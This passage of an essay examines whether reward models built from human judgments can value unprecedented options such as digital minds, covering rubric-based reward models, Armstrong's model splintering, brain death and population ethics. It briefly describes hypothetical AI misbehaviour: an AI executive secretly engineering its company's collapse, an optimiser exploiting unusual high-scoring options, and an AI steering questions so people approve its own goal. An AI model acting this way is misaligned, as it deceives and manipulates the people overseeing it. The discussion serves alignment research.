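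The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings also revealed a mistake, a positive weight on sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. Penalising sycophancy made all three models much less likely to change their rating of a text based on whether the user liked it. The researchers trained the models on poems and mathematical solutions, and the effect carried over to arguments.

In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the training preferences so that a growing share favoured stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and even applied it to film recommendations. Models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric can record that a response treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so the reward model could not easily learn to favour the stereotype.

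Weights learned on some subjects worked on others, which is better evidence for decomposition than a benchmark score. But the paper's "out-of-distribution" tests cover new political topics, new categories of harmful request, a new type of writing and film recommendations. People have judged all of these many times, and the same 89 items apply to them. None of the experiments tested the models on a kind of option without precedent.

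Some of the items also leave the hardest part of the judgment to the grader. To score "excessively harsh feedback", the grader must first judge how much harshness the situation justifies. The attribute, like "undeserved pain", already includes the interaction with context. This works well for feedback on an essay, but the grader might not be able to judge what is excessive in a new kind of relationship between minds.

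### Floors instead of weights

Developers can avoid some trade-offs by setting a minimum. A constrained method might maximise helpfulness only among responses that score at least 0.3 for honesty. It would rule out the response scoring (0.9, 0.1) and choose the one scoring (0.5, 0.5), so developers wouldn't have to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a lie.

However, a floor creates a sharp boundary, so a response scoring (0.9, 0.29) would lose to one scoring (0.2, 0.31). Developers can soften this by applying the floor to the average of many responses, increasing a penalty on dishonesty until the average is high enough. But the final penalty then acts as a weight, and individual responses can still fall below the floor.

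In some settings, Gaebler and colleagues also used a stricter rule, keeping only the candidates with the best score on the targeted behaviour and choosing among those by the other attributes. Under such a rule, a response scoring 0.50 for honesty beats one scoring 0.49, however much more helpful the second is, so small grading errors can decide the outcome. The researchers partly blame imprecise grading for the sycophancy that remained even with strong penalties.

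Setting floors requires fewer judgments than setting weights, but people still have to know where to set each floor. They may agree that two minds should merge only with sufficient consent, but have no idea what would be sufficient when the merged mind will have different preferences from either original mind.

### Options that no single score can rank

Weighted sums, geometric means and gates all end in a single number, so they must rank one of any two options higher or rank them as equal. In *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang objects that some options are instead "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. The choice between having children and devoting oneself to a career may be an example.

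A standard test of whether two options are equally valuable is to improve one slightly. If a career in law and a career in philosophy were exactly equal in value, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't. No single score can reproduce this, because any increase in one of two equal scores breaks the tie.

Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang also criticises designers who weight several criteria and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. She thinks that no formula settles a hard choice, but that people can make one option the better one for them by committing to it. A machine that only predicted this commitment would be acting on a value that nobody had yet created.

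Chang therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices and refer them to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build simplified versions of such tools. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag two candidates as on a par, and the hiring committee would decide what matters most.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), another philosopher, Kangyu Wang, gives designers the best reply. He agrees that a single weighted sum cannot represent such choices, but suggests using several reward models, each with a different permissible set of weights. The system ranks an option first if every model does, and the choice is hard if the models rank different options first.

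In the earlier example, a weighted sum ranks (0.9, 0.1) above (0.5, 0.5) only if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, the models' rankings conflict. Raising the first response's helpfulness to 0.92 lowers the crossover point only to about 0.49, so the rankings still conflict, as the test requires. Raising its honesty from 0.1 to 0.4 instead makes every model rank it higher.

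Each model can still add up feature scores, so the decomposition claim could hold in a weaker form, where the rule for combining features sometimes doesn't rank the options. But someone has to decide which weights are permissible, and pairwise choices are poor evidence for this. Kangyu Wang notes that a person who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deliberating. The models might also disagree about an unprecedented option because nobody knows the right weights, rather than because several sets of weights are permissible.

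He also doubts that people can handle every hard choice. A self-driving car may face many of them on a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose. A decision about whether to create a new kind of mind could usually wait for human judgment, but people would still need some basis for making it.

### The fixed list

Attribute-based reward models depend on a version of premise 1, that people can describe every option completely in terms of features they have already encountered. ArmoRM has 19 attributes, the constitution's rubric has 329 items, and the autoencoder has 65,536 features. Each list is fixed before the reward model scores a new case. Two options with the same prompt and the same score on every attribute get the same reward, even if they differ in other ways.

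Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour missing from the rubric remains outside direct control. Training may even encourage such behaviour if it happens to raise the scores of listed ones. They also dropped 240 items from the full rubric, many of which described behaviours that rarely or never arose in their experiments. This sensibly saved effort on familiar prompts, but an item that had never varied before might be the one that matters most for an unprecedented option.

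The same limitation was useful in the gender experiment, where the rubric resisted a bias because no item let the bias affect the score. But if a society of digital minds contained something valuable that no item described, the rubric would leave that out of the score too, even if every rater had noticed it.

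## Features that always occurred together and then come apart

Even a complete list of features can leave a new option without a definite score. Suppose that everyone people have ever judged was a thinking mind in a living body. They value each such being at 10, and a rock, which has neither feature, at 0. If values add, the contributions of mind and body must come to 10, but the past cases don't settle how to divide the 10 between them:

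| Contribution of mind | Contribution of body | Ordinary person | Rock | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

All three pairs of weights fit every past case, but they give completely different values for a mind that runs as software. Weights of 15 and −5 fit too, and they make having a body a handicap. A million more judgments of ordinary people would not help, because each would show only that the two weights sum to 10. This gap defeats premise 2, that human judgments fix what each feature contributes. People could hardly have avoided the gap, because they have never had a person without a body to judge. Researchers who suspect that raters confuse length with quality, by contrast, can show them a short, excellent answer.

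A learning system will still pick some pair of weights. Many methods choose the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is (5, 5). But if a programmer records mind on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the same method assigns 8 of the 10 points to mind and 2 to body. This change of units alone raises the digital mind's value from 5 to 8.

People know of some living bodies without thinking minds, such as those of patients who have permanently lost consciousness. If people value a healthy person at 10 and such a body at 1, and the values of mind and body simply add, then the mind has a value of 9. If the judgment about the patient could be wrong by two points, so could the 9, and considering more healthy people wouldn't reduce that error. If mind and body interact, the patient's case still shows that a mind adds 9 to a living body, but a mind without a body could have any value.

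### Four pairs that digital minds would separate

Rules that count people, such as one vote each, count minds and bodies together because a person normally has one of each. The two counts would differ if one server ran a thousand minds or one mind operated a thousand robots. People treat conjoined twins as two persons, which suggests that minds matter more than bodies, but each twin has her own brain, so the case doesn't separate minds from the hardware that runs them. We can't tell from familiar judgments whether a vote should go to each running program, each piece of hardware or something else.

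Personal identity has always gone together with a single continuing life. Someone who borrows money today has at most one future self who can repay it next year. If the borrower makes a copy of herself, two people will remember signing the loan. The rule that the borrower should repay does not settle whether each of them owes the full sum, half of it or nothing. Punishment is harder still, because if two copies split a ten-year sentence, neither serves the sentence the judge thought the crime deserved.

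Intelligence and consciousness are already partly separate in animals. A mouse presumably feels pain, though it cannot discuss its plans. The opposite combination, a being that plans brilliantly and feels nothing, had no precedent before computers, and people still disagree about whether any existing machine is an example. When someone's life's work is wrecked, that person loses the project and also suffers over the loss, so people have rarely had to decide whether ruining a project would wrong someone who could feel nothing.

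Finally, death has so far been irreversible. Anaesthetists suspend consciousness every day, and few people object, because the patient wakes up. Switching off a digital mind that has a stored backup stops everything, as death does, but someone could restart the mind. The familiar judgments that permanent endings are bad and short interruptions are acceptable don't settle what to think of a backup that sits in storage for a thousand years, or one that its owner could run but never will.

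### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has studied this problem for years under the name "model splintering". *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, holds that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features. A model splinters when those features stop occurring together and the label no longer fits well. The primer's remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

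*Reward splintering for AI design* applies this to happiness. Happy people tend to feel content, smile, have certain chemicals in their brains and tell surveys that they are happy. They are also biological and have some continuity of identity, though people don't think to mention these features. A person with paralysed face muscles can't smile, and a program that prints "I am happy" for ever has almost none of these features except the statement. Widening the label or coining a new one would do little harm in a dictionary, but the choice can harm people when the label is also a goal. For example, if people with amnesia who can't form new memories don't count as truly happy, an AI that promotes happiness may sacrifice their contentment for anything else.

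*Model splintering formalism* gives the idea a mathematical form. A model consists of a set of features, a set of environments (the combinations of feature values that it covers) and a probability distribution over them. A refinement is a model that is at least as good and covers at least the same ground, together with a map *q* that takes each new description of an old case back to the old description. Suppose *R* is a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of *R* is a reward function *R\** on the new model that agrees with it about the old cases:

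R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

The reward splinters if it does not have exactly one natural refactoring.

In the example of mind and body, the old model has one feature, "person", with a reward of 10. The new model has separate features for mind and body, and *q* maps "mind and body" back to "person". Every division of the 10 points between mind and body is then a refactoring. The equation does not constrain "mind without body", because no old case fits that description. Whether the reward splinters therefore depends on the word "natural", which refers to a standard of simplicity that the formalism does not define. Putting all the weight on mind is just as simple as putting it all on body. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong told the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool.

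*Reward splintering for AI design* also proposes a way for an AI to measure how serious a split is. The AI keeps several reward functions that fit the judged cases, giving more weight to those that are simpler and fit better. It works out the best result it could achieve under each one and averages these results. From this it subtracts the best result it could achieve under a single blended reward. Suppose it gives equal weight to "only minds count" and "only bodies count", and can afford one of three projects:

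| Project | Only minds count | Only bodies count | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digital minds | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 100 living bodies without minds | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 60 ordinary people | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The best result is 1,000 under either reward function but 600 under the blend, so the measure is 400. If the AI could create only ordinary people, the measure would be zero, because the same disagreement about weights would not affect the result.

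When the measure is high, the AI can ask people for more judgments or act conservatively, which here means creating the 60 ordinary people. Acting conservatively gives up 400 points if only minds matter. Asking stops working once the AI can predict that different questions will lead people to different reward functions. The AI would then be choosing its own goal when it chose a question, and getting people to approve that goal.

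*Beyond the human training distribution* illustrates such splits with "almost-illegal teddies", semi-sentient companions that an AI chief executive decides to make from human brain tissue. The AI gives prototypes to shareholders at their annual meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes, all as the AI planned. The shareholders now own the only such teddies in the world, which bring them status and are excellent listeners. Share price and benefit to shareholders used to rise together, but here the price falls to zero while the owners gain something. Someone could estimate whether the gain makes up for the loss. Whether anyone should create such creatures is a harder question, because people's verdict might depend on which analogy came to mind first. According to the post, people would still reach a "non-stupid" verdict, but two people could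 meet that modest standard and reach opposite conclusions.

### Armstrong's posts of 2026

In 2026 Armstrong returned to the subject in a series of posts, now calling the skill "value generalisation". *Value generalisation Theory of Change* argues that human values are formally underdefined. People state their goals in terms such as "human" and "suffering", which come from their picture of the world rather than from physics, and nobody can define them for every possible future. The post's examples of beings that would blur moral categories include uploads (minds copied from brains into software), imperfect uploads, hive minds and mixtures of humans and language models.

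It also gives a reason to expect correlated features to stop occurring together in the cases where people's judgments are weakest. An AI that tries hard to achieve a goal will search for unusual ways to score well, and in unusual cases a high score is less likely to match what people wanted. Suppose a system has learned that only minds count, and a digital mind costs a hundredth as much as raising a child. The system will fill the world with digital minds, the one kind of being that could expose an error in its weights. In a sequel with the same title, Armstrong (2026) proposes that a small research team work on the problem directly.

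According to another post in the series, people handle a strange situation by noticing that it is strange, picking out the relevant concepts and weighing them. Armstrong thinks language models are good at the weighing but bad at the first two steps. He tested this with a disguised version of an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. Armstrong's prompt said that someone had seized a "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid, and asked whether the fellow was human. A Claude model identified the allusion to Plato but still answered that the fellow was human, and its answer didn't raise the possibility that he was the chicken.

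One commenter objected that the test was unfair because Plato's audience could see the bird, whereas the model had only a few misleading words. Armstrong agreed that better descriptions of scenes would solve this case but expected the same weakness to show up in other cases. Another commenter argued that language models absorb human psychology from human writing, so their values should extend about as far as human values do and become uncertain in about the same places. If so, a model would be no worse than people at judging a digital mind, but it could not supply a weight that people had never settled.

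A third objection was that nobody could verify whether such an AI was meeting its moral goals. Armstrong proposed testing, and partly proving, that the AI generalises at least as well as any human. Researchers can run that test on questions where people agree after thinking about them, but they would first need an agreed answer on how to divide value between mind and body.

### Judging the features apart in imagination

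People can also judge cases that have never happened. Philosophers routinely ask people about imagined situations in which two features separate, and a mind without a body is easy enough to describe. If such judgments are reliable, they supply the missing equation, and premise 2 is safe.

The best-known attempt to separate such features is the experience machine, from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In ordinary life, the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend usually goes with actually doing it. Nozick imagined a machine that provides the experience alone. The user can choose a lifetime of wonderful experiences in advance, then floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, believing that everything is real. Nozick thought people would refuse, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. He then imagined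 a machine that would turn the user into any sort of person, and another that would produce any result the user wanted in the world, to see whether anything still seemed to be missing.

When Dan Weijers asked students a version of Nozick's question, 84% declined to connect to the experience machine. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the starting point by asking students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, which they could either stay in or leave for reality. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. If people cared only about contact with reality, or only about the quality of their experiences, it should make little difference which life they were already living. Many people who refuse Nozick's machine probably do so because they don't want to abandon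 the life they know.

People's answers also depend on the equipment. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would use an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill with similar effects. A tank with electrodes suggests helplessness and the risk of malfunction, which Nozick did not mean to test. Respondents may have imagined these details, as those in the asthma study may have imagined pain.

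The judgments still provide some evidence. Around half of De Brigard's students would have left the only life they knew for an unspecified real one, which is hard to explain if they give no weight to contact with reality. The experiments make a weight of zero implausible for many people, but they do not establish what the weight is. In the mind and body example, similar results might rule out (0, 10) and leave everything from (3, 7) to (10, 0) possible. A thought experiment about digital minds would also be harder to control, because someone who imagines an upload may give it a face, a voice and a single continuing life.

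### What happened when death split

Technology separated the features of death, and people had to judge the real cases that resulted. As Franklin and colleagues recount, before the twentieth century death meant that the heart had stopped. A stopped heart was easy to detect, and permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably followed. An AI police officer trained on that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons, because it would count each heart they stopped as a death.

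By the 1950s, ventilators had separated these features in the opposite way, keeping some patients' hearts beating and bodies warm after their brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead. It cited the burden of keeping them on ventilators and the controversy that the old definition caused over organs for transplant. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that most American states adopted in some form from the early 1980s, a person is dead after the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain.

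Doctors, courts and most families have used the new concept for decades, which makes the extrapolation look successful, but agreement on the rule hides disagreement about which patients are dead. In a survey of 1,351 Ohio residents published in 2004, Laura Siminoff and colleagues described three patients. About 86% of respondents classified the brain-dead patient as dead. The other two patients were legally alive, but 57% of respondents classified the one in a severe coma as dead, and 34% classified the one in a persistent vegetative state as dead.

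The law has not settled on one answer either. New Jersey lets people refuse the brain criterion for death on religious grounds. After doctors in California declared the teenager Jahi McMath dead in 2013, her family moved her to New Jersey, where a ventilator supported her body until 2018. Her two death certificates are dated more than four years apart. In 2023 the American commission responsible for the model law paused an attempt to revise it because its drafting committee could not agree.

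With brain death, people could examine real patients, talk to the families and revise their views over half a century, advantages they lack with digital minds. Brain death also separates body and mind in only one direction, leaving a living body without a mind. The new definition kept the word "irreversible", so it gives little guidance about a mind that someone can switch back on. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if doctors learn to rebuild damaged brains.

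### One natural extension, or several

Physics gives the best support for the hope that concepts have a single natural extension. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of energy, which changed somewhat after relativity but clearly continued the old concept. Temperature has at least two successors, the quantity that physicists define and the feeling of being hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics. Armstrong suggests that extrapolation in physics tends to work because the world has a simple underlying description that the older concepts approximated. He doesn't think human values approximate anything like that, though he thinks votes for women followed fairly directly from "all men are created equal".

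Filan raised a difficulty that seems to threaten any extrapolation. Someone who wants a high bank balance might want it high only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Everything the person has done so far fits both this hypothesis and the simpler one that they always want a high balance. Armstrong replied that people can ignore a reversal for which there is no evidence, just as scientists ignore the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue next year. This reply works against arbitrary hypotheses, but "minds matter" and "living bodies matter" are both serious hypotheses with long histories. Blending them cautiously doesn't help if one implies that creating a digital mind is good and the other that it is bad, and Armstrong acknowledges that such blends fail when values are directly opposed.

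Carlsmith thinks that extending a concept to such cases is a philosophical task. Philosophers compare verdicts about cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together. Some questions may have no single correct answer, and Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still want existing moral practice extended to that question in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is. So he wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection. Teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

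He distinguishes capability from disposition. A superintelligence would eventually be able to work out how people would extend their concepts, but it might not be disposed to extend them the same way. He also warns against exaggerating the problem, because an AI can recognise that killing everyone is wrong without subtle philosophy, and it can often ask people about the rest. His main exception is manipulation. If a system can predict how people will respond to every phrasing of a question, its situation is unlike those in which people learned to tell persuasion from manipulation. It cannot simply ask them where the boundary lies, because how it asks may determine the answer.

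Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* considers the more hopeful possibility that a superintelligence would be good at philosophy by default, because whatever makes it intelligent also lets it answer philosophical questions. If there is a fact about how much of a person's value belongs to the mind, such a system might discover it, much as physicists discovered what temperature is. Carlsmith doubts whether there is always such a fact. Suppose one group of thoughtful people would settle on (9, 1) after long reflection, another would settle on (4, 6), and neither would have made a mistake. Even if the system could predict both results perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether a digital mind is worth 9 or 4.

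## Whether the value of a society reduces to its members' welfare

People who agree that a digital mind is worth 9 might still disagree about what a million of them are worth together. One simple answer, that a society is exactly as good as the lives in it, combines three claims, and people can accept the weaker ones without the stronger ones. Welfarism is the view that an outcome's value depends only on how well off the individuals in it are. Separability means that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on individuals who are unaffected by the choice between them. Total utilitarianism is the stronger claim that an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare.

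The economist Amartya Sen made the word "welfarism" familiar. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) criticised utilitarianism without disputing that acts should be judged by their outcomes. In an example he used the same year, a hungry person has a welfare of 4 and a well-fed person has 10. If the well-fed person gives up some food, the hungry person rises to 7 and the well-fed person falls to 8. If instead the hungry person is a sadist and gets to torture the other, their welfare levels change to the same 7 and 8. A welfarist must rank the two outcomes as equally good because the welfare levels are the same, even though one involves torture. Anyone who disagrees thinks that an outcome's value depends on more than welfare levels.

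### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 another economist, John Harsanyi, derived a sum of people's utilities from assumptions that do not include addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the result with very little mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. It concerns prospects, which give chances of various outcomes. Suppose that each person's good and the overall good both obey expected utility theory. Suppose also that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Then one prospect is better overall than another exactly when the sum of people's utilities is higher.

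Expected utility theory supplies the scales. If Ann's favourite fruit has utility 1 for her and her least favourite has utility 0, an apple that is as good for her as a 70% chance of the first and a 30% chance of the second has utility 0.7. The same method gives a scale for the overall good. Ex-Ante Pareto, the condition about what is good for everyone, connects the scales. Suppose one coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get a treat or neither does, and another decides which one of them gets a treat. Each person has an even chance of a treat either way, so the tosses are equally good for both of them and therefore equally good overall. This is Fishburn's condition for two attributes, with people in place of attributes, and it again leads to a sum. If the value of neither having a treat is zero, the value of both having one is the value of only Ann having one plus the value of only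 Bob having one.

An egalitarian can object that the second toss is certain to leave one person with a treat and the other without, whereas the first always gives both the same outcome. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first toss even though neither Ann nor Bob does. Some philosophers therefore accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain and reject it when they are uncertain.

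The theorem also leaves open how utility relates to welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. Two people with a welfare of 5 each then have a combined utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2, although total welfare is 10 in both cases. Ranking outcomes by this combined utility is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Sen pointed out that this view is compatible with Harsanyi's assumptions. Ruling it out requires the further assumption that people should be neutral about risks to their welfare, so that a life at 5 for certain is no better for someone than an even chance of 10 or 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that this assumption looks implausible at first.

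The theorem thus supports adding up something about each person, which may not be welfare. It also assumes that Ann and Bob exist in every outcome, so it does not settle whether creating a third person would be good. Most questions about digital societies likewise concern whether creating new people would be good.

### Adding people

Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 8, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding ten more people at 6 raises the total from 80 to 140 but lowers the average from 8 to 7, so total utilitarians approve of the addition and average utilitarians do not.

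Adding a hermit with a welfare of 6, who never meets anyone, lowers the average to about 7.8 if the other ten people are at 8, but raises it to about 4.2 if they are at 4. The hermit's life is the same in both cases and nobody else's welfare changes, yet on the average view, creating the hermit is an improvement only in the second case. The average view is therefore welfarist but not separable.

The average also includes the dead. Sider (1991) describes the resulting objection in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, using a hermit and the ancient Egyptians, whom Derek Parfit had made the standard example. Suppose a thousand Egyptians lived at 2. Creating the hermit then raises the average even if the ten living people are at 8. If archaeologists found that the Egyptians had actually lived at 9, creating the hermit would lower it. But most people think Egyptology has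 no bearing on whether to create someone today.

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, offers averagists a reply. He divides time into periods, averages the lifetime welfare of everyone born in each period, and adds up the averages. The Egyptians then do not affect the value of a life that begins now. Grill admits that a life's value still depends on its contemporaries. He finds this hard to accept for people who already exist but more plausible for future people, whose welfare he thinks may matter only collectively. If a trust fund will benefit somebody born in 2207, and that year's population turns out to be twice as large as expected, he is willing to say that the benefit is worth half as much.

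Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, answer that contemporaries can be just as irrelevant as people from the distant past. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason to consider the Egyptians than people have now. They also describe a case in which Grill's rule prefers an outcome that is worse for everyone. Two people born in the first period have welfare levels of 21 and 31, and one born in the second has 11, so the averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone's welfare is lowered by 1, the averages become 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45. Parents can rarely control so precisely when a life begins, but the operator of a digital mind could choose any starting date.

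The average view also has the awkward consequence that creating one person whose life is worse than nothing can be better than creating ten whose lives are well worth living. In the original example, adding ten lives at 6 lowers the average to 7, but adding one life at −2 lowers it only to about 7.1.

Averaging may matter less in practice than these cases suggest. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many non-additive views come to agree with additive ones when enough individuals are unaffected by a choice. Suppose *N* unaffected individuals have an average welfare of *b*. Adding *m* individuals at welfare *w* changes the average by

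m(w − b) / (N + m)

As long as *m* is much smaller than *N*, this is nearly proportional to *m*(*w* − *b*). The average view then behaves like critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount (here *b*) from each person's welfare before adding.

Suppose we can either raise ten billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2, or leave them at 1 and create new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, raising the existing people is better on the average view, however many people we could create. Now add ten trillion unaffected beings at 0. Creating a hundred billion people brings the average to about 0.016, while raising the existing people brings it to only 0.002, so creating people is now better on the average view. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least this large relative to the human population, partly because it includes past animals. But nobody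 knows its average welfare, and mass copying of minds could eventually produce more of them than the background contains.

### What a society might add

Three kinds of view give weight to facts about a society that a list of separate lives would leave out.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has developed the idea that inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. A crude version of this view takes total welfare and subtracts half the gap between each pair of people. A society of two people at 10 and 4 then scores 14 − 3 = 11, which is less than the 12 for two people at 6. Members' welfare levels interact under this rule, since one person's gain can make another's position count against the outcome. A million members form about 500 billion pairs, but the same rule covers all of them, and people could learn it from small groups.

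The crude rule is already welfarist, because it uses only welfare levels. A welfarist who also wants separability can give priority to the worse off instead, or count the harm of inequality in each person's welfare. Harsanyi did the latter when he allowed that someone whose income stays the same may suffer when others become richer. Neither substitute captures unfairness that nobody feels. Temkin's own view goes beyond welfare levels because it depends on whether people are at fault for being worse off, which is hard to judge for a mind whose designer made it wasteful.

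Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposes that additional people matter more when the population is small. Sider reports that Hurka compares this with the effort people make to save the last members of an endangered species. Sider constructs a simple rule with this property but does not endorse it. The rule lists everyone with a good life from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, divides the second's by a number *r* slightly above 1, the third's by *r*², and so on. If *r* is 1.01, ten people at welfare level 8 are worth about 76.5, close to their total welfare of 80, but no number of people at that level can be worth more than 808.

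The upper limit avoids what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies that, for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. But Sider's rule gives the best-off people the greatest weight, so it ranks two people with welfare levels of 10 and 0 above two people at 5 each. Diminishing value is another interaction among members, because the value one life adds depends on the number and quality of the other lives. A total utilitarian could try to explain diminishing value by the company, skills and security that new people bring to a small group, all of which raise the group's welfare. Hurka, however, says that many people value early additions more than later ones even apart from such effects.

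The philosopher Charles Taylor makes the most direct claim about wholes, distinguishing public goods from "irreducibly social" ones. Robert Moore's *Charles Taylor's Langue Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving* explains the distinction through national defence and friendship. Countries provide defence collectively for practical reasons, but one person could in principle be protected alone, whereas no one can have a friendship alone. Rothfork's teaching notes on Taylor's essay, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, quote his view that treating a culture as valuable only instrumentally "rests on a confusion". For Taylor, someone who plays music or does physics cannot specify what is good about it apart from the practice that gives it meaning, so the practice is not one of several possible means to that good.

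This shows that the good cannot exist without the practice, but not that the practice has value beyond what it gives to the people in it, since a means can be irreplaceable and still be only a means. Taylor's claim is stronger if the practice is part of the good itself, as an opponent is part of a game of chess. The good is then a feature of the whole, like one of Moore's organic unities, and we may not be able to detect it from the members' welfare levels.

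A welfarist will count a social good such as friendship as part of the members' welfare. If Ann and Bob would each be at 6 without their friendship and are at 8 with it, the friendship is worth 4, and the sum of their welfare includes that value. This works for many social goods and may work for all of them, but it changes what people must know to judge a life. They cannot put Ann at 8 without knowing about Bob, and if living in a free society is part of her welfare, they must also judge the society. On this view, the society's value is still the sum of its members' welfare, but people can no longer work it out by judging each life separately.

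Harsanyi's proof has a related difficulty. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, it assumes that any outcome for Ann could occur alongside any outcome for Bob. They consider this harmless because ethical theory can discuss cases that are merely logically possible. But it is logically impossible for Ann to be friends with Bob while he has no friends. The assumption is safe only if "outcome" means a welfare level, since Bob could have the same welfare level while being friends with Ann.

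### One giant or a million copies

Digital minds would make these disagreements practical. Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They model it on Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to require giving it everything. Some of their nine routes to such beings make one mind better off, for example by giving it more intense pleasures. Others depend on digital minds needing few resources and existing in large numbers. In one of their examples, the energy that supports a human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year.

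*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this runs together one individual outweighing humans and a crowd outweighing them. On the total view the distinction makes no difference, but it does on most others. The table assumes that no one else exists:

| Rule | One mind at 8 | A million identical minds at 8 | One mind at 8,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
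| Total welfare | 8 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Total above a critical level of 5 | 3 | 3,000,000 | 7,999,995 |
| Sum of square roots (prioritarian) | 2.8 | 2,828,427 | 2,828 |
| Average welfare | 8 | 8 | 8,000,000 |
| Sider's rule with *r* = 1.01 | 8 | 808 | 8,000,000 |
| Total, counting identical lives once | 8 | 8 | 8,000,000 |

The million minds are worth a thousand times as much as the giant under the prioritarian rule, but the giant is worth about ten thousand times as much as the million minds under Sider's rule. Ordinary human experience is little help in choosing between these rules, because nobody has had to compare populations or welfare levels so far apart.

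The last column also requires judging a life no human has lived. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether, as minds get larger, their welfare rises more slowly or more quickly than the resources they need. If it rises more slowly, the most efficient society has vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it rises more quickly, a few enormous ones. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size were human size. So even under the total view, a society's value may depend on lives that people don't know how to judge.

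### Whether identical lives count separately

On the total view, a million identical runs of one good life count a million times. The same is true on critical-level and prioritarian views, although each run contributes 3 or 2.8, respectively, instead of 8. On the average view, extra runs add nothing if everybody is at 8, whether or not they are identical. Under Grill's rule, the value depends on when the runs start. A million runs that all start this year have an average of 8, while one run a year for a million years would add up to 8,000,000 if no other lives began in those years.

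None of these rules gives weight to variety, because the list of welfare levels can be the same whether the lives are duplicates or all different. Someone who thinks a million different lives are better than a million runs of the same life must therefore count variety as a feature of the whole society, in addition to its members' welfare. The last row of the table gives the extreme case, where a duplicate life adds no value.

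That rule gives an implausible result for suffering. If duplicates add nothing, an operator who starts a second run of a life of torment does no further harm. Bostrom also noted, in a 2006 paper on duplicated brains, that a large enough universe would already contain every possible human experience somewhere. Then, if only distinct experiences counted, nothing anyone did could make the total better or worse. Another problem is that a trivial change in one run, such as a differently coloured wall, would double the value of the pair. A defender could let value rise gradually with the difference between lives, but would need a way to measure that difference. A defender could also treat variety as a separate good, added to the welfare in each run, so that the torment would count in full each time.

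Past judgments cannot settle whether a society's value depends on the number of lives or the number of distinct lives, because the two numbers have always been equal, as far as anyone knows. Bostrom and Shulman's tentative view that two identical runs of a digital mind contain twice as much experience as one would favour counting each run, but a person could accept it and still think that variety matters.

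Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Some rules for aggregating welfare give very different results depending on the answer. The sum of square roots, for example, is 2,828,427 if the million runs are a million people, but 2,828 if they are all one person with a combined welfare of 8,000,000. Total welfare is the same either way, so a total utilitarian can value the runs without settling personal identity.

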